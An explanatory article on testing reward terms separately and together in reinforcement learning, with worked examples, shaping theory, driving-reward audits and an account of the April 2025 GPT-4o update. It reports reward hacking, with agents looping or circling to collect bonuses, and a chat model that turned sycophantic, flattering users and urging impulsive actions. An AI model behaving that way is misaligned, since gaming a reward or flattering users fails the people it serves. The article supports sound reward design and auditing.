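# Testing Reward Terms Separately and Together in Reinforcement Learning

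## What a composite reward is, and why good parts can make a bad whole

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a procedure scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Engineers use this method to teach simulated robots to walk, and AI companies use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and solves problems. The reward is often a sum of parts, each meant to encourage or discourage one thing. Parts that work well alone can produce bad behavior together, even when each measures exactly what its designer intended.

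### The vocabulary, on a moon landing

Lunar Lander is a small simulated control problem in which a spacecraft has to land in the center of a landing zone on as little fuel as possible. That outcome is the *task objective*: what the designers want, measured separately from the reward they train on. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses its actions. Here it takes in things like position, speed and tilt, and puts out a choice of engines to fire. One recorded attempt, from the start to a landing or a crash, is a *rollout* or trajectory. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards discounted:

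$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A *reward term* is one separately computed part of the reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) lists the terms for Lunar Lander: a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing, penalties for using the main and side engines, and a group of extra terms for staying upright, approaching the pad slowly and touching down on both legs.

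The extras are *shaping terms*. Designers add them to make learning easier, not because they want an upright spacecraft for its own sake. Without them, an untrained policy would fire its engines more or less at random and almost never land, so it would rarely receive the reward that matters. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to animal training and describes shaping as a change that speeds learning without altering the best policy. Shaping aims to leave the best policy unchanged, but only particular constructions guarantee this. The standard one is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a score assigned to states. An ordinary bonus for something that seems helpful has no such guarantee.

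### Returns add, best policies do not

The *composite reward* is the single number that the learner receives at each step:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each $r_i$ is a reward term, and its *weight* $w_i$ sets how much it counts. A term can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the situation, but the terms must be combined as a weighted sum.

For a fixed policy, the adding up carries over to returns. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average return that policy π earns from term i alone. Then

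$$J(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + \dots + w_n J_n(\pi)$$

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose a landing policy earns on average 90 from landing, −20 from fuel and 15 from shaping. Its total is 85. If the designers double the weight on fuel, the same policy scores 65, and they can work that out without running anything. MacGlashan and colleagues build a set of diagnostic tools on this property.

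Training, however, changes the policy. It searches for the policy with the highest total reward, and changing the reward can change which policy it finds. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that when two problems differ only in their rewards, the best achievable value under the summed reward is not, in general, the sum of their separate best values. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, with positive weights, the best value for the weighted sum of rewards is at most the weighted sum of the separate best values. This is because each separate optimum can use its own policy, while the composite reward must be optimized with a single policy. The bound limits the score but does not show what behavior earns it.

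### Finish or loop

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a vehicle can either drive to the finish line, which earns a task reward of 10, or loop around part of the course forever, which earns a task reward of 0. The designers add two bonuses to help it learn. Bonus A is for passing a checkpoint, and bonus B is for picking up a token beside it, both off the direct route. Looping earns 6 from each bonus, while finishing earns nothing from either.

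| Reward used in training | Return of "finish" | Return of "loop" | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10 | 0 | finish |
| Task + A | 10 | 6 | finish |
| Task + B | 10 | 6 | finish |
| Task + A + B | 10 | 12 | loop |

Each bonus passes a test on its own, but using both makes the agent fail the task. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward from behavior that does not serve the task objective.

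Nothing about the returns is strange here. They add exactly as they should. What matters is finish's lead over loop, which starts at 10, drops to 4 with one bonus and to −2 with both. The best policy depends only on the sign of that lead, so a tester who trains with one bonus and watches the vehicle sees perfect behavior, and has no hint that more than half of the safety margin has gone. Measured on the task, adding A costs 0, adding B costs 0, and adding both costs 10. (The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate ones is an interaction.)

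The weights matter too. If both bonuses have the same weight w, loop wins once 12w exceeds 10, at a weight of about 0.83. With only one bonus, loop wins above about 1.67. A team that tunes each bonus separately could settle on 1.5 for both and see no problem in either run, but that weight is well above the 0.83 threshold that applies when the bonuses are combined.

Testing bonus A in isolation can reasonably mean either using it without the task reward or adding it to the task reward, and the choice also changes which policy is best. Looping is best without the task reward, scoring 6 against 0 for finishing, but finishing is best when the task reward is included, scoring 10 against 6 for looping.

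### When it can happen

Good terms can combine into a bad reward only if they disagree about which policy is best. If one policy is best for every term separately, it is also best for any sum of them with non-negative weights, because a policy that beat it on the sum would have to beat it on at least one term. This result appears in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The example above has no such policy, since finishing is best for the task and looping is best for the bonuses.

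That result concerns optimal policies, but real training stops well short of those. The same work notes that two rewards with identical optimal policies need not lead to similar learned policies. Shaping, for example, can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still change what the system has learned after a given number of updates.

In the loop example, both bonuses favor the same bad behavior, so a designer might spot it by looking at what each one rewards. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) contains a toy problem where the trouble is harder to spot. The system moves once, to one of three states, and stays there. State 2 is best under the first reward alone and state 3 under the second alone, but state 4 is best under their sum. For example, suppose (these numbers are not the paper's) that state 2 scores 10 on the first reward and 0 on the second, state 3 scores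 0 and 10, and state 4 scores 6 on both. State 4 then has the highest total, 12 compared with 10 for each of the others. The paper adds a third feature that doesn't affect either reward and is present in states 2 and 3 but not in state 4. Both separately trained systems would therefore preserve this feature, while the jointly trained system would lose it, and watching the separate systems would not show that it was at risk.

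For language models there is a more hopeful result. Developers usually train these with a penalty for drifting from a starting model, the reference, and the penalty (a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence it uses to measure drift) changes the mathematics. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, show that under this objective the best policy for a weighted sum follows directly from the best policies for the parts:

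$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \prod_k \left( \frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right)^{\alpha_k}$$

Here y is a response, $\pi_k$ is the policy trained on reward k alone, and $\alpha_k$ is that reward's weight in the sum. The formula divides the probability of y under each $\pi_k$ by its probability under the reference policy, raises that ratio to the power $\alpha_k$, and multiplies the results together.

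This does not fix the loop example, but it makes the problem predictable. Suppose the reference finishes and loops equally often, and the coefficient on the KL penalty is 1. Then, by the formula, the system loops in about one in 22,000 rollouts under the task reward, one in 56 with one bonus added, and 88% with both. The shrinking lead now shows up as a rising rate of looping, which a few hundred rollouts might catch. With a coefficient of 0.1, the rate with one bonus would be too low for anyone ever to see.

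The formula is exact only if each separate policy is the true optimum for its reward, which finite networks and imperfect training do not achieve. The experiments in *PoEM* are still encouraging. *PoEM* trained one policy for correctness and one for response length on mathematics problems, and one policy for correct calls and one for short thinking on tool calling (having a model issue commands to outside software). In both settings, each single-reward policy matched the jointly trained policy on at most one of the two behaviors, while the composed policy came close on both. The experiments used small models (Qwen3-1.7B for tool calling) and combined two rewards at a time.

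### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this may have happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and users found the new version sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

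OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff test many small training adjustments independently, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each "had looked beneficial individually". One change added a reward term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles the loop example, where the task reward of 10 was still available but no longer decided the outcome.

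The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which were run on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no deployment evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

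OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, late on Sunday, April 27. It began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

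The evidence does not quite show that this was the loop example at full scale. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports an ablation, in which the company would have retrained the model with one change left out and measured the difference. "Beneficial individually" can also only mean beneficial on the evaluations OpenAI had, which did not include one for sycophancy. Perhaps the changes were harmful only in combination. Or perhaps the thumbs signal alone would have done most of the damage, and OpenAI missed it because its tests did not measure sycophancy. These faults have different remedies, and only runs with and without each change, scored for sycophancy, could distinguish them. Memory and fresher data are not reward terms, so even a clear interaction among these changes would not be purely one between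 rewards.

### How a total becomes a training signal

OpenAI's accounts don't list reward terms or weights, but published work on reasoning models gives more detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a very simple composite reward. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic, the Chinese company DeepSeek summed two equally weighted terms, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the result, lists many projects that used the same two terms and one that combined accuracy with length.

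Most of these projects trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of answers from the current policy and computes the total reward of each. It then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, a step known as group normalization. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the formula:

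$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the total reward of answer i, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than a baseline, here the other answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If correctness and format are worth one point each and four answers total 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, typically needs a second large network to estimate the baseline. GRPO computes the baseline from the group and so, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, often uses far more samples per prompt. Standard GRPO normalizes the total reward after combining the terms, which can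 change each term's effective weight.

### The order of work

It makes sense to start by checking each term by itself, before any training, because this takes almost no effort and can catch a wrong sign or a reward for the wrong event. The next step is to compute the whole reward on recorded rollouts. In the loop example, anyone with one recording of a loop and one of a finish could have found that the loop scores 12 and the finish 10 without training anything. But this requires somebody to have a recording of the loop, or to think of it.

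In isolation runs, the team trains with one term alone or with one term added to the task reward. These runs are the first step that takes a lot of compute, and they show whether a term teaches what it should. Both bonuses would have passed them, so the team then has to train with the terms together to measure how they interact. If a fault turns up, the team traces it to the terms, the weights or the training algorithm. Last, the team audits the reward and the trained policy, using measures of the task objective that are independent of the reward. For GPT-4o, a sycophancy evaluation would have been one such measure.

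## Checking a single term before any training

A reward term is usually a few lines of code, and many of its faults show up as soon as someone runs it on situations where the correct reward is obvious. Finding those faults after training means working backward from the policy's behavior.

### What the term is for

The check starts with a written sentence stating what the term measures, whether it rewards or penalizes that thing, and whether the designers want that outcome for its own sake. In Lunar Lander, low fuel use is part of the task objective and staying upright is shaping. When it is unclear which kind a term is, it helps to ask whether anyone would object to a policy that did the task well but scored badly on the term. If nobody would, the term is shaping.

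*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a warning from Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might "find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal".

The label also determines what the team can do with the term later. The team can rewrite a shaping term in potential-based form so that it cannot change which policy is best. Doing this to a fuel penalty would defeat its purpose, because the penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

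*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) provides a good worked example. The researchers trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. Their baseline reward had eight terms. Only two described the task, one for matching the speed and one for matching the turning rate. The other six penalized things like jerky commands, high torque and falls. The researchers then added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 meters, and legs that are symmetric and not twisted.

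### Running the code on known cases

The tester builds a few states by hand, writes down what the term should return for each, and compares that with what it does return. For the humanoid, the states might be a robot standing straight, one tipped forward, and one with a knee bent past its limit. For a language model, the states are written answers: a correct one, a correct one in unusual notation (1/2 where the answer key has 0.5), an empty one, and one that the length limit cut off.

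The first thing to check is a term's sign, which needs a test in every direction. Jeon and colleagues end an episode when the robot tips too far, but their printed condition has no absolute-value sign, so taken literally it would miss falls in one direction. Their printed joint-limit penalty contains motor torques, although the text describes limits on joint angles. Both may be typos that never reached the code. Two function calls would show whether they did, one with the robot tipped backward and one with a joint past its limit and the motors idle.

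A term's units can matter more than its weight. One term in the humanoid reward takes the change in a joint's target angle, divides it by the control timestep of 0.01 seconds, squares the result and multiplies by −0.001. A change of 0.1 radians gives a penalty of 0.1. If the code passed the angle in degrees, the same movement would give a penalty of 328, while the reward for matching the speed is at most 10.

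The *range* check calculates what the term returns at its extremes and in the states where an untrained policy will spend its time. The speed term returns 10 times exp(−error²/0.5). If a robot stands still when told to run at 3.5 meters per second, its error is 3.5 and the term returns about 0.0000000002. Small improvements from there add almost nothing to the reward, so the robot can learn that speed from this term only if training also includes slower commands or something else gets the robot moving.

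*Missing values* cause faults that are harder to notice. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewards for solving planning puzzles. One of them divides the change in the number of achieved goals by the number already achieved, which is undefined when that number is zero. For language models, a common case is an answer the scoring code cannot read. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an unreadable one defaults to 0, the term rewards the model for giving an unreadable answer instead of a wrong one.

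A term's effect also depends on *how often it is given*. At a discount factor of 0.99, one point at every step forever adds up to 100 points, while a one-time reward counts only once. The humanoid's penalty for a fall is 100, and perfect tracking gives a maximum of 15 per step, so seven steps of perfect tracking, or 0.07 seconds, outweigh the penalty. A fall reduces the robot's total reward far more by ending its chance to earn future rewards than through the penalty.

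A short scripted rollout then gives the term's total over an episode, which can be compared with the task reward. In their ordinary form, the three shaping terms for the humanoid together give at most 11 points per step. A robot can collect nearly all of these points by standing still with good posture, so more than 40% of the 26-point maximum for tracking and shaping does not depend on running.

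Episode endings need their own test, because a constant per-step term can reward the agent for stopping. Shuhailo and colleagues note that accumulated step penalties can outweigh the value of a long but good solution. Suppose success earns 10 and each step subtracts 0.1. A 120-step solution then totals −2, and a policy that can end the episode at once by failing scores higher, with 0.

### The loop test

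Another check is to move the agent away from some state, bring it back to exactly that state, and add up the term's rewards along the way. If the total is positive, the agent may be able to keep collecting reward by repeating the trip for as long as the episode lasts.

The standard example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* trained a system to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the system rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost none while heading away. (In the retelling in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the bicycle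 circles the goal instead, but the flaw in the reward is the same.) Eighteen years later, the agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* did the same thing in a boat-racing game, circling to hit the same targets and never finishing the race.

A bonus of 1 for each step toward the goal, with no penalty for stepping away, is the simplest example of the flaw in the bicycle reward. The agent gets 1 each time it steps away and back. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever gives a return of about 50. Going straight to a goal six steps away gives 5.85 in bonuses, and a goal reward of 10 brings the total to only about 15.

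The obvious fix is to subtract 1 for each step away, so that the rewards for a round trip sum to zero. More generally, when rewards are not discounted, the shaping rewards around any cycle of states should sum to zero, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

A loop that gains reward is a fault only if the term is a shaping term. A delivery robot that earns a point per parcel and returns to the depot for more is doing its job. When a tester checks whether a loop returns to the same state, that state includes everything the reward code stores. For example, code that gives a checkpoint bonus once per episode must store a flag, so a vehicle that comes back to the same place with the flag set is in a different state.

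### Paying for a change in score

With discounting, the zero-sum rule needs adjusting, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the correct form. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. In a navigation task this could be closeness to the goal. The shaping term for moving from s to s′ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

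Over a rollout of T steps, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives at a state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Discounting makes the two terms equal in size, so they cancel, leaving only the first and last potentials. This cancellation is called telescoping.

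Take a step from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 5, and back again, at γ = 0.99. The step forward pays 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95. The step back pays 0.99 × 4 − 5 = −1.04, which discounting reduces to −1.0296. The loop's discounted total is −0.0796. A test for this takes a few lines:

```
def discounted_total(term, states, gamma):
    steps = zip(states, states[1:])
    return sum(gamma**t * term(s, s2)
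               for t, (s, s2) in enumerate(steps))

phi = lambda s: s
F = lambda s, s2: 0.99 * phi(s2) - phi(s)
assert abs(discounted_total(F, [4, 5, 4], 0.99) + 0.0796) < 1e-9
```

The table compares the three ways of rewarding progress. The agent starts in a state with potential 4, six steps from the goal, and the finished state has potential 0. The table omits the goal reward.

| Shaping term | One loop | Looping forever | Going straight to the goal |
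|---|---|---|---|
| +1 toward, 0 away | 1 | 50.25 | 5.85 |
| +1 toward, −1 away | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.85 |
| Potential-based | −0.0796 | −4 | −4 |

The small loss per loop in the last row does not deter looping, because the agent loses 4 in total whether it loops forever or finishes. Which option is better therefore depends only on the task reward. Whether a loop produces a loss or a gain depends on how the designer scores the states. If each state's score is minus its distance to the goal, a trip from −5 to −4 and back gains 0.0995. This gain is harmless, despite its resemblance to the bicycle's flaw, because looping forever and finishing both earn 5 in total. Checking only for a positive number would raise false alarms in such cases, so the correct loop test for a discounted potential-based term is whether a cycle of n steps from s totals exactly (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s).

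### Why the best policy stays the same

Write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterward. Adding F shifts every return from s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted part does not depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the same for any choice of Φ.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, any other kind of change can produce a worse policy unless the designers know more about the task. An ordinary bonus may still be harmless in a given task, but there is some task in which it does harm, so the team has to show that it does no harm in theirs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result by characterizing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

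For a composite reward, the useful consequence is what happens when a team adds several such terms:

$$\sum_i w_i \big(\gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)\big) = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \Phi = \sum_i w_i \Phi_i$$

A weighted sum of potential-based terms is also potential-based, and its potential is the weighted sum of their potentials. The terms therefore cannot jointly change the optimal policy, whatever their weights. In the example of the vehicle that looped for two bonuses, if both bonuses had been potential-based, finishing would have kept its lead of 10 over looping with neither bonus, one, or both. Potential-based terms are the only common kind for which passing a test alone is enough to establish how a term affects the optimum when combined with others.

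Checking a term before training does not settle how it will affect learning. In a 2003 note, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q estimates already include the potential. The potential works as a first guess about which states are good, and a good guess saves a lot of exploration. If the potential Φ equals the true best value of every state, the best action gives a shaped reward of zero at every step and every worse action gives less than zero, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. If the guess is bad, the agent has to unlearn it, and a real training run may end before it does.

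The sum of two potentials can also be a worse guess than either one alone. Suppose one rises by 1 with each step toward a door, and another, meant to keep the robot off the wall around the door, falls by 1 with each of those steps. Each gives a clear signal alone, but their sum doesn't change as the robot approaches, so the robot must find the door by chance.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof holds only if the term left over from the telescoping sum, γᵀΦ(s_T), is the same for every policy. Implementations usually ensure this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. Suppose the potential measures closeness to a goal and a robot starts at potential 4. It can end the episode by parking safely at potential 0, for a task reward of 1, or by crashing into a wall beside the goal at potential 9, for a task reward of 0. Ignoring discounting, parking totals 1 + 0 − 4 = −3 and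 crashing totals 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. With the potential set to zero at both endings, parking still totals −3, but crashing drops to −4. A unit test should step into each kind of ending and confirm that the code uses zero there, however close to the goal the agent was.

The same arithmetic explains the trouble with step penalties. At γ = 0.99, a constant penalty of 1 per step equals potential-based shaping with Φ = 100 everywhere, since 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, so it is harmless in a task that never ends. If the task does end, proper shaping would subtract 100 on the last step, but the step penalty subtracts only 1. The penalty is therefore equivalent to harmless shaping plus a bonus of 99 for ending the episode, whether by success or by failure.

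The discount factor in F also has to match the learner's. If the code omits it and computes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), it adds an ordinary bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct term at every step. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is only 1% of Φ(s′), but it still rewards staying in states where Φ is high.

Finally, the potential must not depend on the policy. A score from a table, or from a network trained beforehand and then frozen, meets this condition. A score that the current policy produces, such as its estimated chance of success, does not, because Φ(s₀) then differs between policies and no longer cancels when they are compared. If Φ were each policy's exact expected return, every policy's expected shaped return would be zero, so good and bad policies would score the same. A potential that changes over time for other reasons can still telescope if the code subtracts the same number on leaving a state that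 it added on arriving. Code that recomputes the old state's score with an updated network breaks this without any visible error.

### What happened on a humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used small problems such as grid worlds, and they generally found that it made learning much faster. Jeon and colleagues tested whether this held for a robot with ten controlled leg joints. They compared the eight baseline terms alone, the baseline plus the three shaping terms in direct form (adding the score itself to the reward at every step), and the baseline plus the same three terms in potential-based form. They trained each version ten times, with 4,096 simulated robots at once, and compared returns on the baseline terms only, so that the shaping rewards could not inflate the result.

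All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but the paper calls this gain marginal. The variance of its final returns between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. However, ten runs are few for comparing variances. If the returns are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a twofold gap in one direction or the other about three times in ten.

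The behavior differed more than the scores did. Baseline policies often ran with their legs turned inward and fell during fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. In theory, potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but these runs may not have reached the best policy, and the shaping evidently steered training toward a different and better one than the baseline. Direct shaping produced an average height of 0.596 meters, close to the target of 0.60, while the potential-based version averaged 0.639. Whether the greater height is a fault depends on the label from the first step. If the designers wanted a height of 0.60 meters, they needed the direct term, but if the height was only a hint, the direct term kept the robot near it long after the hint had stopped being useful.

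The clearest difference came when the team varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Potential-based terms gave consistent results over far more of the range than direct terms. At high weights, direct terms pulled the policy away from the baseline reward. The upright-torso term was the most harmful, because a running body leans and sways. At ten times its tuned weight, it gives up to 50 points per step, compared with 15 for tracking. A potential-based term rewards only changes in posture, which are small over a hundredth of a second, so multiplying its weight by ten changes the reward much less. Because the sweep changed only one term at a time, it gives little evidence about scaling several together.

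In their experiment, Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term, departing from the form in the proof, because they found that discounting there made learning unstable. They kept γ at 0.99 in the learner. With the discount left in the shaping term, a robot that holds a perfect posture, with a score of 1, loses 0.01 at every step, and a robot also loses reward when its posture improves by less than about 1%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the discount technically gives up the guarantee. By the arithmetic above, this change adds a direct bonus worth 1% of each score, which is too small to matter much beside the tracking terms.

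A later test by Shuhailo and colleagues in 2026 gave a similar result on learning speed but also showed a drawback. They trained policies with PPO on nine kinds of planning puzzle from a 2023 competition, keeping the network and settings fixed and changing only the reward. Potential-based shaping solved 41.6% of the problems, the highest of nine methods, while a plain reward at the end of each attempt solved 40.4%. That lead is small given three runs per method, and it varied by puzzle. Shaping solved more block-stacking problems (70.2% against 62.9%) but fewer ferry problems (5.5% against 7.4%).

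On a different set of problems, about planetary rovers, shaping increased the number solved, but the solutions were often much longer. Without discounting, a reward given only at the end is the same for short and long solutions, and potential-based shaping does not change that. A team that wants short solutions has to add a separate reward term for length, label it as part of the task objective, and accept that it can change the best policy.

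## Checking the whole reward on recorded behavior before training

Even if each reward term passes its own tests, the full reward can still score a bad rollout above a good one. The easiest way to check for this is to score a fixed set of recorded rollouts with the full reward and compare the resulting order with a person's judgment.

The set should include successes, ordinary failures, and tempting failures, in which the system fails at the task while doing something that at least one term rewards. For the vehicle with two bonuses, stalling at the start is an ordinary failure and looping is a tempting one. Any half-trained policy produces plenty of ordinary failures, but tempting ones usually take some effort to collect. For each term, the team can work out how to earn it while failing at the task, and script that behavior. It can also record policies left over from earlier versions of the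 reward. The person should rank the rollouts before seeing any scores. The team should keep each term's score beside the total, because the separate scores show which term is responsible when the total puts the rollouts in the wrong order.

### A crash that outscores a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks for rewards and applied them to 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on training self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers closely, writing to their authors to fill in missing details.

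One of Knox and colleagues' checks compares *preference orderings*. If people agree that one rollout is better than another, the reward should give it the higher return. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. The table shows their estimates for these two cases and a successful drive, using the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator. The estimates assume a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h and no discounting.

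| Term | Success | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per meter of progress | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.05 per km/h of speed gained | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.00002 × collision damage (0 to 1) | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| −2 × share of the car on the sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × share of the car in the other lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |

Presumably everyone would rather the car stay parked than crash, but the crash scores 501 points more. Every term has the right sign, so the fault is in the weights. The collision weight would have to be about 25 million times larger just for the two to score the same.

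Nine of the ten papers allowed this comparison (collisions were impossible in the other one), and the crash had a higher return under seven of the nine rewards. Under one of those seven, the car loses 1,100 points in penalties for the crash but earns 18,000 points for its speed beforehand. Another of the seven was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.

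### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward can put all three drives in the right order and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an *indifference point*, the success rate p at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards with the right order was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1, and crashing halfway returns −10.1. If a car that tries to cross succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, its expected return equals that of waiting when p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A car that crashes once for every five successful crossings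 therefore gets about the same average return as one that never enters the intersection. The designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 1,800 to make waiting the better choice unless the car manages 1,000 crossings per crash.

The other reward had the strictest indifference point of the nine, but it was still only about 1 km of driving per collision. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but its formula gives about −2,342, which produces the 1 km figure.) Knox and colleagues compared these figures with a rough estimate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are legally drunk. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The estimates depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, but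 no reasonable change to those would close the gap.

A low collision penalty can help early in training, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues say a team can instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The low penalty is then temporary shaping, and the final reward still reflects the risk that people would accept.

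### Shaping, loopholes and double counting

Knox and colleagues also looked for *unsafe shaping*, meaning rewards for a style of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless. They judged that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, two more arguably did, and four did not. The shaping terms rewarded behavior such as staying in the center of the lane, overtaking, and not changing lanes. These rewards can discourage good driving, such as when a car should change lanes to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that the researchers studied closely. None of the eight described its shaping separately from its true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping. A team that keeps shaping separate from the true reward can rank the recordings with and without it and see whether the order changes.

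To check for *learnable loopholes*, the tester takes a rollout in which a trained policy behaves badly, edits it as little as possible to remove the bad behavior, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, there is probably a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already tuned their rewards to remove them. They did find a mild one in the racing game, where the car didn't take the best line through the track because it got more reward for staying in the middle.

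The remaining four checks produce warnings rather than proof of a fault. A *missing attribute* is an outcome that people care about but the reward omits. If a reward covers progress but not passenger comfort, it doesn't penalize harsh acceleration or braking. Sometimes a term is present but too crude to capture the outcome. If a term measures the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes, and a ranking that includes both would expose the problem.

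*Redundant attributes* are terms that measure the same outcome. The paper's example is a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Suppose the designers set the collision penalty at 10, made up of 5 for injuries, 2 for other people's property and 3 for damage to the car itself. The repair term then subtracts another 3 for the same damage to the car. The total penalty is now 13, with 6 for damage to the car and 5 for injuries, although the designers meant injuries to count for more. Each term is sensible and would pass a test by itself. The designers can't delete either one, because the repair term also covers ordinary wear and the collision term also covers harm to people. They have to split the collision penalty into its parts and remove the part for damage to the car.

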